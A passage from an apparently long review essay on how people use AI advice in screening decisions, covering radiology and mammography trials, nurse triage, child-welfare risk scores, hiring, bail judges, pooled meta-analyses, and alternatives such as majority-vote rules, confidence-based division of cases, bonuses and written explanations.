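The estimate of d is harder to reconcile with the fact-checking experiment. Radiologists gave their own evidence slightly less than full weight, while people in the fact-checking experiment seemed to give their own evidence too much weight and the AI the right amount. Kovach and colleagues' results are closer to the radiology study's, because people in their experiment with faces also gave the AI too little weight. The tasks and estimation methods differ, and no one has yet established which difference matters.

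AI may also change how doctors use other information. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists without AI gained most from a patient's clinical history in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw AI predictions, they gained less from it in those cases than in others. This would be a serious drawback, because the history is what a radiologist can add to an AI that sees only the image. Agarwal and colleagues found no such interaction between AI and clinical history on average, but a reversal between cases may not show up in an average.

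### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better with the AI on the two main findings. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the data on all 227 radiologists to study which ones did better with AI. He included 15 findings and counted any probability above 50% as a "yes". By this measure, radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high partly because some findings, such as a fractured shoulder, are rare and easy to rule out.

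Martin compared two traits, accuracy without AI and calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's confidence matches how often they are right. A radiologist who is 98% confident on average but right 90% of the time is not well calibrated. When analysing how a radiologist's reading of one patient changed with AI, he measured both traits on other patients. Otherwise, one unusually bad reading would make a radiologist look both unskilled and greatly helped by AI.

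| Difference between radiologists | Associated change in the gain from AI |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more accurate, equally well calibrated | −0.69 points |
| One standard deviation better calibrated, equally accurate | +0.49 points |

Less accurate radiologists had more room to improve, but they benefited more if they also judged their own accuracy realistically. Combining the two numbers with the average gain of 0.52 points suggests that a less accurate but well-calibrated radiologist would gain about 1.7 points, while an accurate but poorly calibrated one would lose about 0.7.

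This fits the fact-checking experiment's suggestion that people need to learn how often they themselves are wrong. The evidence is modest, though. Accuracy alone narrowly missed statistical significance as a predictor (p = 0.052), and the link with calibration weakened when Martin measured calibration in another common way. He also only observed existing differences between radiologists, so the results don't show that teaching radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use AI.

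### Nurses and intensive-care patients

Nurses also screen when they decide which patients need urgent attention, but with less time and more varied information. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses review ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked with no AI, a predicted probability of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both.

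In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

Those percentages are relative to how well people told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies four points higher than stable patients. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points, and a 100% loss would close it. At a loss of 120%, nurses would be more worried about stable patients than about emergencies.

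Some of the misleading predictions were about patients whom participants judged easily without help. Participants and the algorithm had different strengths, so using both should have worked well, but wrong predictions led participants to misjudge patients they could otherwise have judged correctly. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong.

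The losses were nearly twice the gains. If every prediction were either as good or as bad as these extremes, the AI would have to be right roughly 60–70% of the time for the gains to balance the losses. Morey and colleagues object to such averaging because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster. Their objection is strong where one missed emergency does more harm than many needless checks. But a hospital also needs to know how often disasters happen, and it can't learn that from ten selected cases. The experiment also included only a dozen licensed nurses, so it is mainly evidence about students.

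### From harm per error to net effect

All of these test sets contain far more AI errors than a clinic would see. Researchers need them to, or they would have too few errors to study. But the overall result then depends on a mixture that the researchers chose:

net change in accuracy = (share of right advice × gain when right) − (share of wrong advice × loss when wrong)

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, students reading X-rays became 13.0 percentage points more accurate after seeing the AI's advice when it was right, and 9.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Their overall gain was 4.4 points, which implies that the AI was right on about 62% of the images. If the gain and loss stayed the same, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy by 10.7 points, and one that was right less than 42% of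 the time would lower it.

Applying the same reasoning to the mammogram experiment requires a realistic rate of missed cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on an AI that classified 68.1% of three-dimensional mammograms as low risk, and 99.8% of the women in that group had no cancer. Of 10,000 women, about 6,800 would be classified as low risk, and about 14 of those would have cancer. A reader would therefore have to see about 10,000 mammograms to encounter as many missed cancers as Taib and colleagues put into a set of 60.

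Suppose that 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer and the AI flags 46 of them. If readers caught only 39% of the other 14 cancers, instead of 71%, because the AI had not flagged them, they would miss between four and five more. The benefit depends on the 46 cancers that the AI flags.

| Rise in the hit rate on flagged cancers | Extra cancers found | Cancers lost to the AI's silence | Net change per 10,000 women |
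|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.3 | 4.5 | −2.2 |
| 10 points | 4.6 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| 15 points | 6.9 | 4.5 | +2.4 |

In the clinic, the AI would need to raise the hit rate on the cancers it flags by almost ten percentage points for as many cancers to be found with it as without it. It would need to raise the rate by about 17 points in the 60-case test set, where it flags only 26 cancers and misses 14. An AI that raised the rate by 12 points would therefore look harmful in the experiment even though it would slightly increase the number of cancers found in the clinic.

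This calculation assumes that readers in a clinic, with a different AI and a different threshold, would behave as they did in the experiment, and there is good reason to doubt that. Without AI, the readers in the experiment recalled 79% of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. The AI in the example fails to clear about 3,100 healthy women in 10,000. If readers recalled 79% of them, they would recall a quarter of everyone screened, far more than any screening programme could accept. The 14 women must have had unusually suspicious mammograms, or the readers must have been much quicker to recall women than they are at work.

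The harm per missed cancer could also be higher or lower in practice. The readers in the experiment had little experience with AI and saw it fail on nearly half the cases. Readers who have seen an AI be right for months may search less carefully when it marks nothing. But many programmes have two people read each mammogram, and the second may catch what the first misses. Trials in live screening programmes avoid these assumptions by counting the cancers radiologists find with and without AI.

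## Screening systems in use

Researchers who study a working screening system can measure how AI advice affects real decisions, but they often learn the truth about only some of the cases. This selective feedback can mislead them, as it misled the hiring manager in the earlier models.

Suppose an AI recommends 100 applicants and advises against another 100. A manager hires 60 of the recommended applicants and 10 of the others. Of these, 45 of the 60 do well, as do 8 of the 10. She seems good at overriding the AI, since 80% of the people she hires against its advice do well, compared with 75% of the people she hires on its recommendation.

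But she also overrode the AI 40 times by rejecting applicants it had recommended, and nobody knows how those applicants would have done. If 30 of them would have done well, 18 of her 50 overrides were right, but if only five would have, 43 were right.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The software searches public records about the family and gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will go into foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the score for foster care is 18 or more, the software flags the report, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

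After the launch, a fault made the software treat some information about families as zero, so it displayed some incorrect scores, though most stayed close to the correct value. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared how workers had responded to correct and incorrect ones. This is the closest to a natural experiment on advice of differing quality, although the quality varied by case rather than by person.

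Workers followed incorrect scores less often than correct ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The workers had information that the score lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could still look up the family's correct records in the county's database. They had learned to interpret those records before the score existed.

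These results don't show that workers recognised the errors. Someone who ignored the score and judged each report from the call and the records would also investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, because those families were at higher risk. But workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Of the reports that should have carried the flag, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

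In a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the fault had not affected scores at random. Families whose displayed scores were too low tended to be at higher risk than other families with the same correct score. Workers investigated the families with the low scores more often, and those investigations more often led the county to offer services or reopen an earlier case. Workers did not seem to miss serious cases because of the low scores.

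Mistaken flags may have done some harm. Workers seemed more likely to investigate when a flag appeared by mistake than in similar cases without one, and these investigations led to services less often. That would be over-reliance, but only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, too few to be sure. This pattern is also compatible with the earlier 57%, since a mistaken flag may influence workers less than a correct one but still influence them.

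Both papers measure decision quality by what investigators did after visiting a family, so they can't count the children whom workers wrongly left uninvestigated.

### Whether risk scores protect children

Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated the reports about them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used these records in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for only some households. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score.

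Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse and neglect also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had preregistered the six components but not the index. The evidence that the score protected children is encouraging but not conclusive.

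The teams chose differently which children to investigate, but they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The children they left uninvestigated later had fewer worrying hospital visits than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

The score summarised a family's past contact with social services and took no account of the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved teams the work of piecing together the family's history, so they could consider what had changed. Teams with the score referred slightly more often in their notes to timing and to who lived with whom. The benefit was concentrated in cases that were unclear or took a long time to discuss. If this explanation is right, measuring how often people followed the score would miss most of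 the benefit, because the score helped people who did not follow it.

The law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, teams with the score did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial supports the claim that teams did better with the score than without it, but it doesn't establish that they did better than the algorithm would have alone.

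A similar tool had little influence in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. They found only two decisions that changed because of the score. Both times, the team reconsidered a decision not to investigate because the score was high (16 and 20).

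Staff accepted scores that matched their own judgment and found reasons to dismiss those that didn't. They often objected that the score was based on old records and did not include information from the new report. This was true, and sometimes a good reason to override the score, but they never raised the objection when the score supported their decision.

Staff also found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called 12 "a very neutral number". The scale ranks children by risk, so a middle score does not mean a 50% chance of entering foster care within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but staff discussed only the scores.

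The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference between the two counties. Teams in Douglas County looked at the score after reaching a provisional decision, while teams in the randomised trial looked at it before deliberating. But the counties also differed in other ways, and Eiermann and colleagues did not measure whether decisions were right.

### Managers who overrule a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. After companies adopted the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. But the managers who made the most exceptions hired people who left sooner.

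Managers who made more exceptions had worse results, which should not have happened if they mostly made exceptions because they had information the test missed. This comparison covers only people who were hired, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked at green applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired. These workers still tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. How long someone stays is only part of what makes a good hire, although it matters a lot in jobs with high turnover.

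### AI interviews as new evidence

An AI can also give recruiters evidence they would not otherwise have. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report rating their skills. In both trials, recruiters drew up a shortlist. A hiring manager then interviewed the candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen a report.

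The first trial included 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs who had completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the reports and recruiters who saw only résumés and an automated résumé score. In the second trial, the researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job to a hiring process with or without the AI interview.

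| | Report shown or hidden | AI interview added or not |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted candidates | 140 | 70 |
| Passed the final interview, without AI report | 29% | 34% |
| Passed the final interview, with AI report | 46% | 54% |
| Difference | 17.5 points | 20 points |
| Approximate 95% range | 1 to 34 points | −3 to 43 points |

The ranges, calculated from the standard errors, are very wide. In the second trial, each group had 35 shortlisted candidates, and the difference between the groups was only seven people.

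Only the first trial isolates the effect of the report. In the second, about 75% of invited applicants never completed the AI interview, and recruiters in practice ignored them. Those who did complete it may have been more motivated, which could partly explain the higher pass rate.

A pass rate doesn't directly measure how many good applicants the recruiters rejected. But in the first trial, random assignment made the two pools about equally good, so if recruiters shortlist the same number from each, a higher pass rate means they reject fewer good applicants. Each recruiter worked either with reports or without them, so differences between recruiters may have contributed to the difference in pass rates. The researchers also don't know how well anyone performed in the job. Two of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

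The result is plausible because the reports contained information that résumés lacked. In the second trial, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI found no sign of. An independent programmer who checked 60 interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgements. Neither trial tested how well the AI alone would have chosen the shortlist.

### Recruiters' control over the AI

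At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI lists 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters choose whether to look at the list before they search the database themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies and found that recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 of them (63%).

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance rather than accuracy. They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the AI's list and 0.85 when they looked at it. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given 0.70. They conclude that recruiters and the AI together produce the fairest results.

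Recruiters chose when to look at the AI's lists, so differences between vacancies could explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The AI's full lists had a ratio of 0.66 for vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.64 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where they didn't look. Looking at a list can't change who is on it, so the difference of about 0.05 between 0.66 and 0.61 must come from the vacancies. That difference is as large as the one in whom recruiters contacted. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether the AI helped recruiters find better candidates.

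Recruiters who use AI may have less control over hiring than they think. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who used generative AI at work. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but some let AI write the job description, interview questions and scoring guide, and passed its interview summaries to hiring managers, who rarely checked the transcripts. One recruiter saw no need to double-check which applicants her AI filtered out.

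If recruiters never see that the AI rejected a candidate, they can't override the rejection. Switch rates don't measure this influence because the recruiter never forms an opinion that differs from the AI's. Interviews with 22 people can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the person's final decision matters less if the AI has already chosen the cases and the criteria.

### Judges who override risk scores

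A judge deciding on bail never learns whether a defendant she keeps in jail would have returned to court if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone, so their cases give an idea of how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

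Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking details of a case. Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the few who override well.

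The evidence does not support replacing judges with an algorithm everywhere. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a trial in which one judge saw risk scores for a random selection of cases. Seeing the scores did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, but decisions based on the scores alone would have been less accurate than the judge's.

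Bushway and colleagues, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, studied sentencing in Maryland, where clerical errors had produced some wrong recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to research by Albright that Fogliato and colleagues cite.

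### AI in breast-screening programmes

Breast-screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers they miss, because some women develop symptoms before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. Counting them gives researchers a partial record of cancer among women whom radiologists did not recall.

The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms rated 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the rating, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

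Lång and colleagues published the figures for cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and those for interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | Two radiologists | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1.9% | 2.1% |
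| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the results make an increase of more than about a fifth unlikely. The planted-error experiments measured harm from the AI's misses separately, whereas the trial measured any such harm together with the benefits. The overall result was favourable.

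Screening found 76 extra cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may help some women, while others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them.

The trial changed both the advice that radiologists received and the number of radiologists who read each mammogram. The change in the number of readers explains the reduced workload, but it is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, because one radiologist would normally detect fewer cancers than two would. The AI's marks and risk ratings are a more likely explanation, although radiologists with fewer mammograms to read may also have read them more carefully. The trial can't separate these effects, and it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

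A large German study comes closer to measuring the effect of advice, because two radiologists read every mammogram whether or not they used AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers about 463,000 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. They also recalled slightly fewer women with the AI (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3). The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed.

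The German software also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their assessment after about 1,100 of roughly 4,000 alerts (about 27%), and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without the alert.

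## Pooled results and other ways to use the two judgements

Studies of working systems rarely include a group in which the AI decides alone, but many laboratory experiments do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

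In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input first and the person made the final decision. Other researchers have tried replacing this arrangement, or changing what people are paid and shown. Some of these changes make people follow the AI more and others make them follow it less, so whether a change helps depends on whether people were following the AI too much or too little.

### The average of 106 experiments

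Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each of 370 comparisons as an effect size, g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| People with AI compared with | g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
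| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows, which matter most, show that teams typically did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better judge, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In each of two tasks from a single study, the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

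Part of the pattern would appear even without any such difference in skill. In the ten data sets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted 34% of its correct answers and rejected 80% of its wrong ones on average. If people in both tasks did the same, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would classify 81% of birds correctly, the same as without the AI, but only 63% of reviews, ten points below the AI alone. People who mostly keep their own answers lose much more accuracy when the AI is the better judge than when they are. But the actual bird-watchers gained nine points, which suggests that they were also good at choosing between the two answers.

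Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the pooled results.

### What the average hides about screening

The figure of −0.23 depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. The averages of +0.46 and −0.54 combine to −0.23 if the AI was better in about 69% of the evidence. With weaker AIs or more expert participants, the overall result could have been positive.

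An effect size also gives little information about how many decisions change. An effect of −0.23 is a loss of about two percentage points if the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is ten points, but only about one if it is five. The experiments differed greatly, with participants ranging from online workers to doctors.

Screening is closest to the tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, where the average was −0.27. The results in that average usually come from a single measure, such as accuracy, that counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. The pooled average can't show whether people at a checkpoint prevent such errors.

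In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits, which may mean that researchers left some disappointing results unpublished. The comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone showed no such pattern.

A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). When the researchers left out experiments with unusual results, the second figure shrank to −0.20.

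Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included results for the AI alone. For the rest, we can't tell whether the person improved on the AI's performance. The synthesis also excludes simple predictive models, so it leaves out most of the detectors and risk scores that screeners use. A second AI model checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, although the two models could miss the same errors.

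In this newer set, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, and teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These comparisons are across separate experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose a rule under which nobody receives advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This amounts to a majority vote among the two people and the AI.

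To test the rule, the researchers used more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines and criminal rearrest. For each case, they tried every possible pair of unaided people and calculated how often the rule gave the right answer. They compared this with how often people with AI advice had been right.

The rule did better in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.5 points. The reason lies in what happened after a disagreement:

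| When the person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ended up right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

So the rule reduces under-reliance but also lets through more of the AI's mistakes. It still improves decisions overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. If the AI were usually wrong when people disagreed with it, the same change could make decisions worse.

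The second person's 47% also shows that the judgements were not statistically independent. Unaided people were right about 69% of the time overall, so the cases the AI got wrong seem to have been harder for people too.

Based on these rounded averages, the rule is about 77% accurate, no better than the AI alone. The rule's advantage over the AI varied between data sets, but an employer who can let the AI decide has much less to gain from the rule than one who must keep a person involved.

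In this comparison, the rule also used more labour than the advised person, who worked alone, because it needed a second person in 20–49% of cases. Where two people already judge every case, as in many breast-screening programmes, the rule would instead save labour.

The choice of the second person makes a large difference. In the five data sets where the same people worked with and without advice, weak performers did 17 points better when paired with a strong performer than when given advice. When paired with another weak performer, they did about one point worse than with advice. An employer could therefore reserve its best people for the disputed cases.

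In 16 further comparisons, people received explanations or other information from the AI. Advice did better in three of these, all from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone on that task were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgement was barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The largest gap was six points, when participants saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy.

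The rule did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but that count overstates its advantage. In three of the 11, participants saw highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews without the AI's answer. They had no recommendation to follow, so their results are a poor test of how people use advice.

Berger and colleagues calculated all this from existing answers. In a workplace, the first person might take less care, knowing that a colleague might settle any dispute. The rule also found more of the positive cases in every data set but cleared negative ones more accurately in only half of the data sets. A checkpoint that adopted it might catch more threats but also search more harmless bags.

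### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Another option is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to find the best division without testing every design and tried it in the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

They first measured how often people are right when they see each probability from the AI. They call this function V(x), where x is the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer compares the two for each value of x:

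- If V(x) is higher, a person should decide.
- If x or 1 − x is higher, the AI should decide alone.

The approach assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If that holds, V is enough to predict the result of any design, regardless of people's biases or effort. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They did worse than the AI when this estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Between those limits they did better, because they could search for evidence.

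In the second stage, about 2,000 other people each judged statements under five designs. The next table compares their results with the predictions from the first stage.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
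| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary advice. Almost none of the gain came from showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them. Withholding it changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

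The division also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds on each statement when they decided everything with the AI's help. When the AI decided some of the statements alone, people's average time across all statements was 20 seconds with the first design and 16 with the second.

The predictions were good but not perfect. People without AI did better than expected, probably because the statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind V.

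In this design, people can't override the AI's confident answers, so they can't under-rely on them, but they also can't correct the ones that are wrong. In the remaining cases, people don't see the AI's probability, so they can't over-rely on it either.

If this method were applied to the earlier baggage example, an AI deciding only for accuracy would pass every bag, because an alarm raised the chance of a threat only to 8%. The employer would have to use a score that counts a missed threat more heavily than a needless search, which the method allows. To measure V and calibrate the AI, the employer would also need the right answers for a sample of all cases, including rejected applicants and uninspected bags.

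The August 2026 version of the paper adds a calculation for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search. The model alone is right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of statements between the model and people would still leave 13.9% to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Letting people decide every statement with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so its true accuracy is probably higher.

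### Paying people to think for themselves

Many employers can neither automate decisions nor add a second person, so they have to improve how one person uses advice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that some over-reliance is a rational response to pay. Someone who earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one and bears an effort cost λ for working it out will accept the AI's answer whenever

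P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Accepting can therefore pay even when the person is more likely to be right. A bonus for correct independent work offsets the effort.

They tested this with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves. One group earned six pence per correct answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they had answered independently. The third earned three pence, plus six more if they had answered independently when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

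| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often, but the evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is much weaker. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in accuracy as highly significant, though it is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would often arise by chance. The gain of about seven points where people are better than the AI is more promising but still uncertain.

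The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correctly judged photographs in five minutes with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer with a long queue might prefer to offer no bonus.

Some people collected the bonus without thinking independently, by choosing to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's answer, which they had just seen. This happened most with the flat bonus. The fall in direct acceptance therefore overstates the fall in the AI's influence.

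Both bonuses are meant to reduce over-reliance, but they discouraged people from accepting the AI's answer even where its judgement was better than theirs. They would be a poor choice for recruiters who already override good advice too often. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* (Bastani and Cachon) suggests that such bonuses would also have to grow as the AI's errors became rarer.

### Advice with written reasons

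Written reasons might help people tell good advice from bad. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In 2024, 72 people connected with the organisation and 156 students screened 48 entries to a health equity competition. They had two and a half minutes to pass or reject each entry.

Participants saw no AI advice, a recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with written reasons. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 entries. The table shows how often people's decisions matched its recommendation, whether or not they had seen it.

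| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The first column shows how much agreement would have occurred without a recommendation. The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points, and the reasons added only two more. The reasons had an effect mostly when GPT-4 rejected an entry on subjective grounds, such as quality. People followed those rejections 12 points more often when they saw reasons. Experts and students responded similarly.

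More agreement did not lead to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3,002 decisions from the experiment. People screened better with either kind of advice than with none, but adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a later version of the paper, in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. When recommendations came with reasons, people rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should advance.

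Written reasons therefore reduce under-reliance but can increase over-reliance. They could still raise accuracy when the AI is far better than its users, which may be why explanations look helpful in the pooled results for generative AI. In this experiment, over-reliance led people to reject good entries. The panel's opinion is an imperfect guide to which entries were good, because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

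### When others can see who follows the AI

People may also reject advice to avoid looking dependent on it. This effect was small in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, the 2025 experiment described earlier. In a decision between two options, it would lead to roughly two fewer correct answers in every 100.

"Non-instrumental" means that participants had nothing material to gain from making a good impression. Employees who want a promotion have more at stake, so they may agree with the AI even less if a manager can see how often they do so.

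Hiding individual follow rates from managers could reduce this kind of under-reliance at almost no expense. It would not help someone who follows the AI too readily, and might remove a reason for that person to check its recommendations. The employer would also lose a record of disagreements that it could use to show staff how often they and the AI are right. As a compromise, the employer could show each employee's record only to that employee and judge performance by the accuracy of final decisions.

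### A deliberately weaker AI

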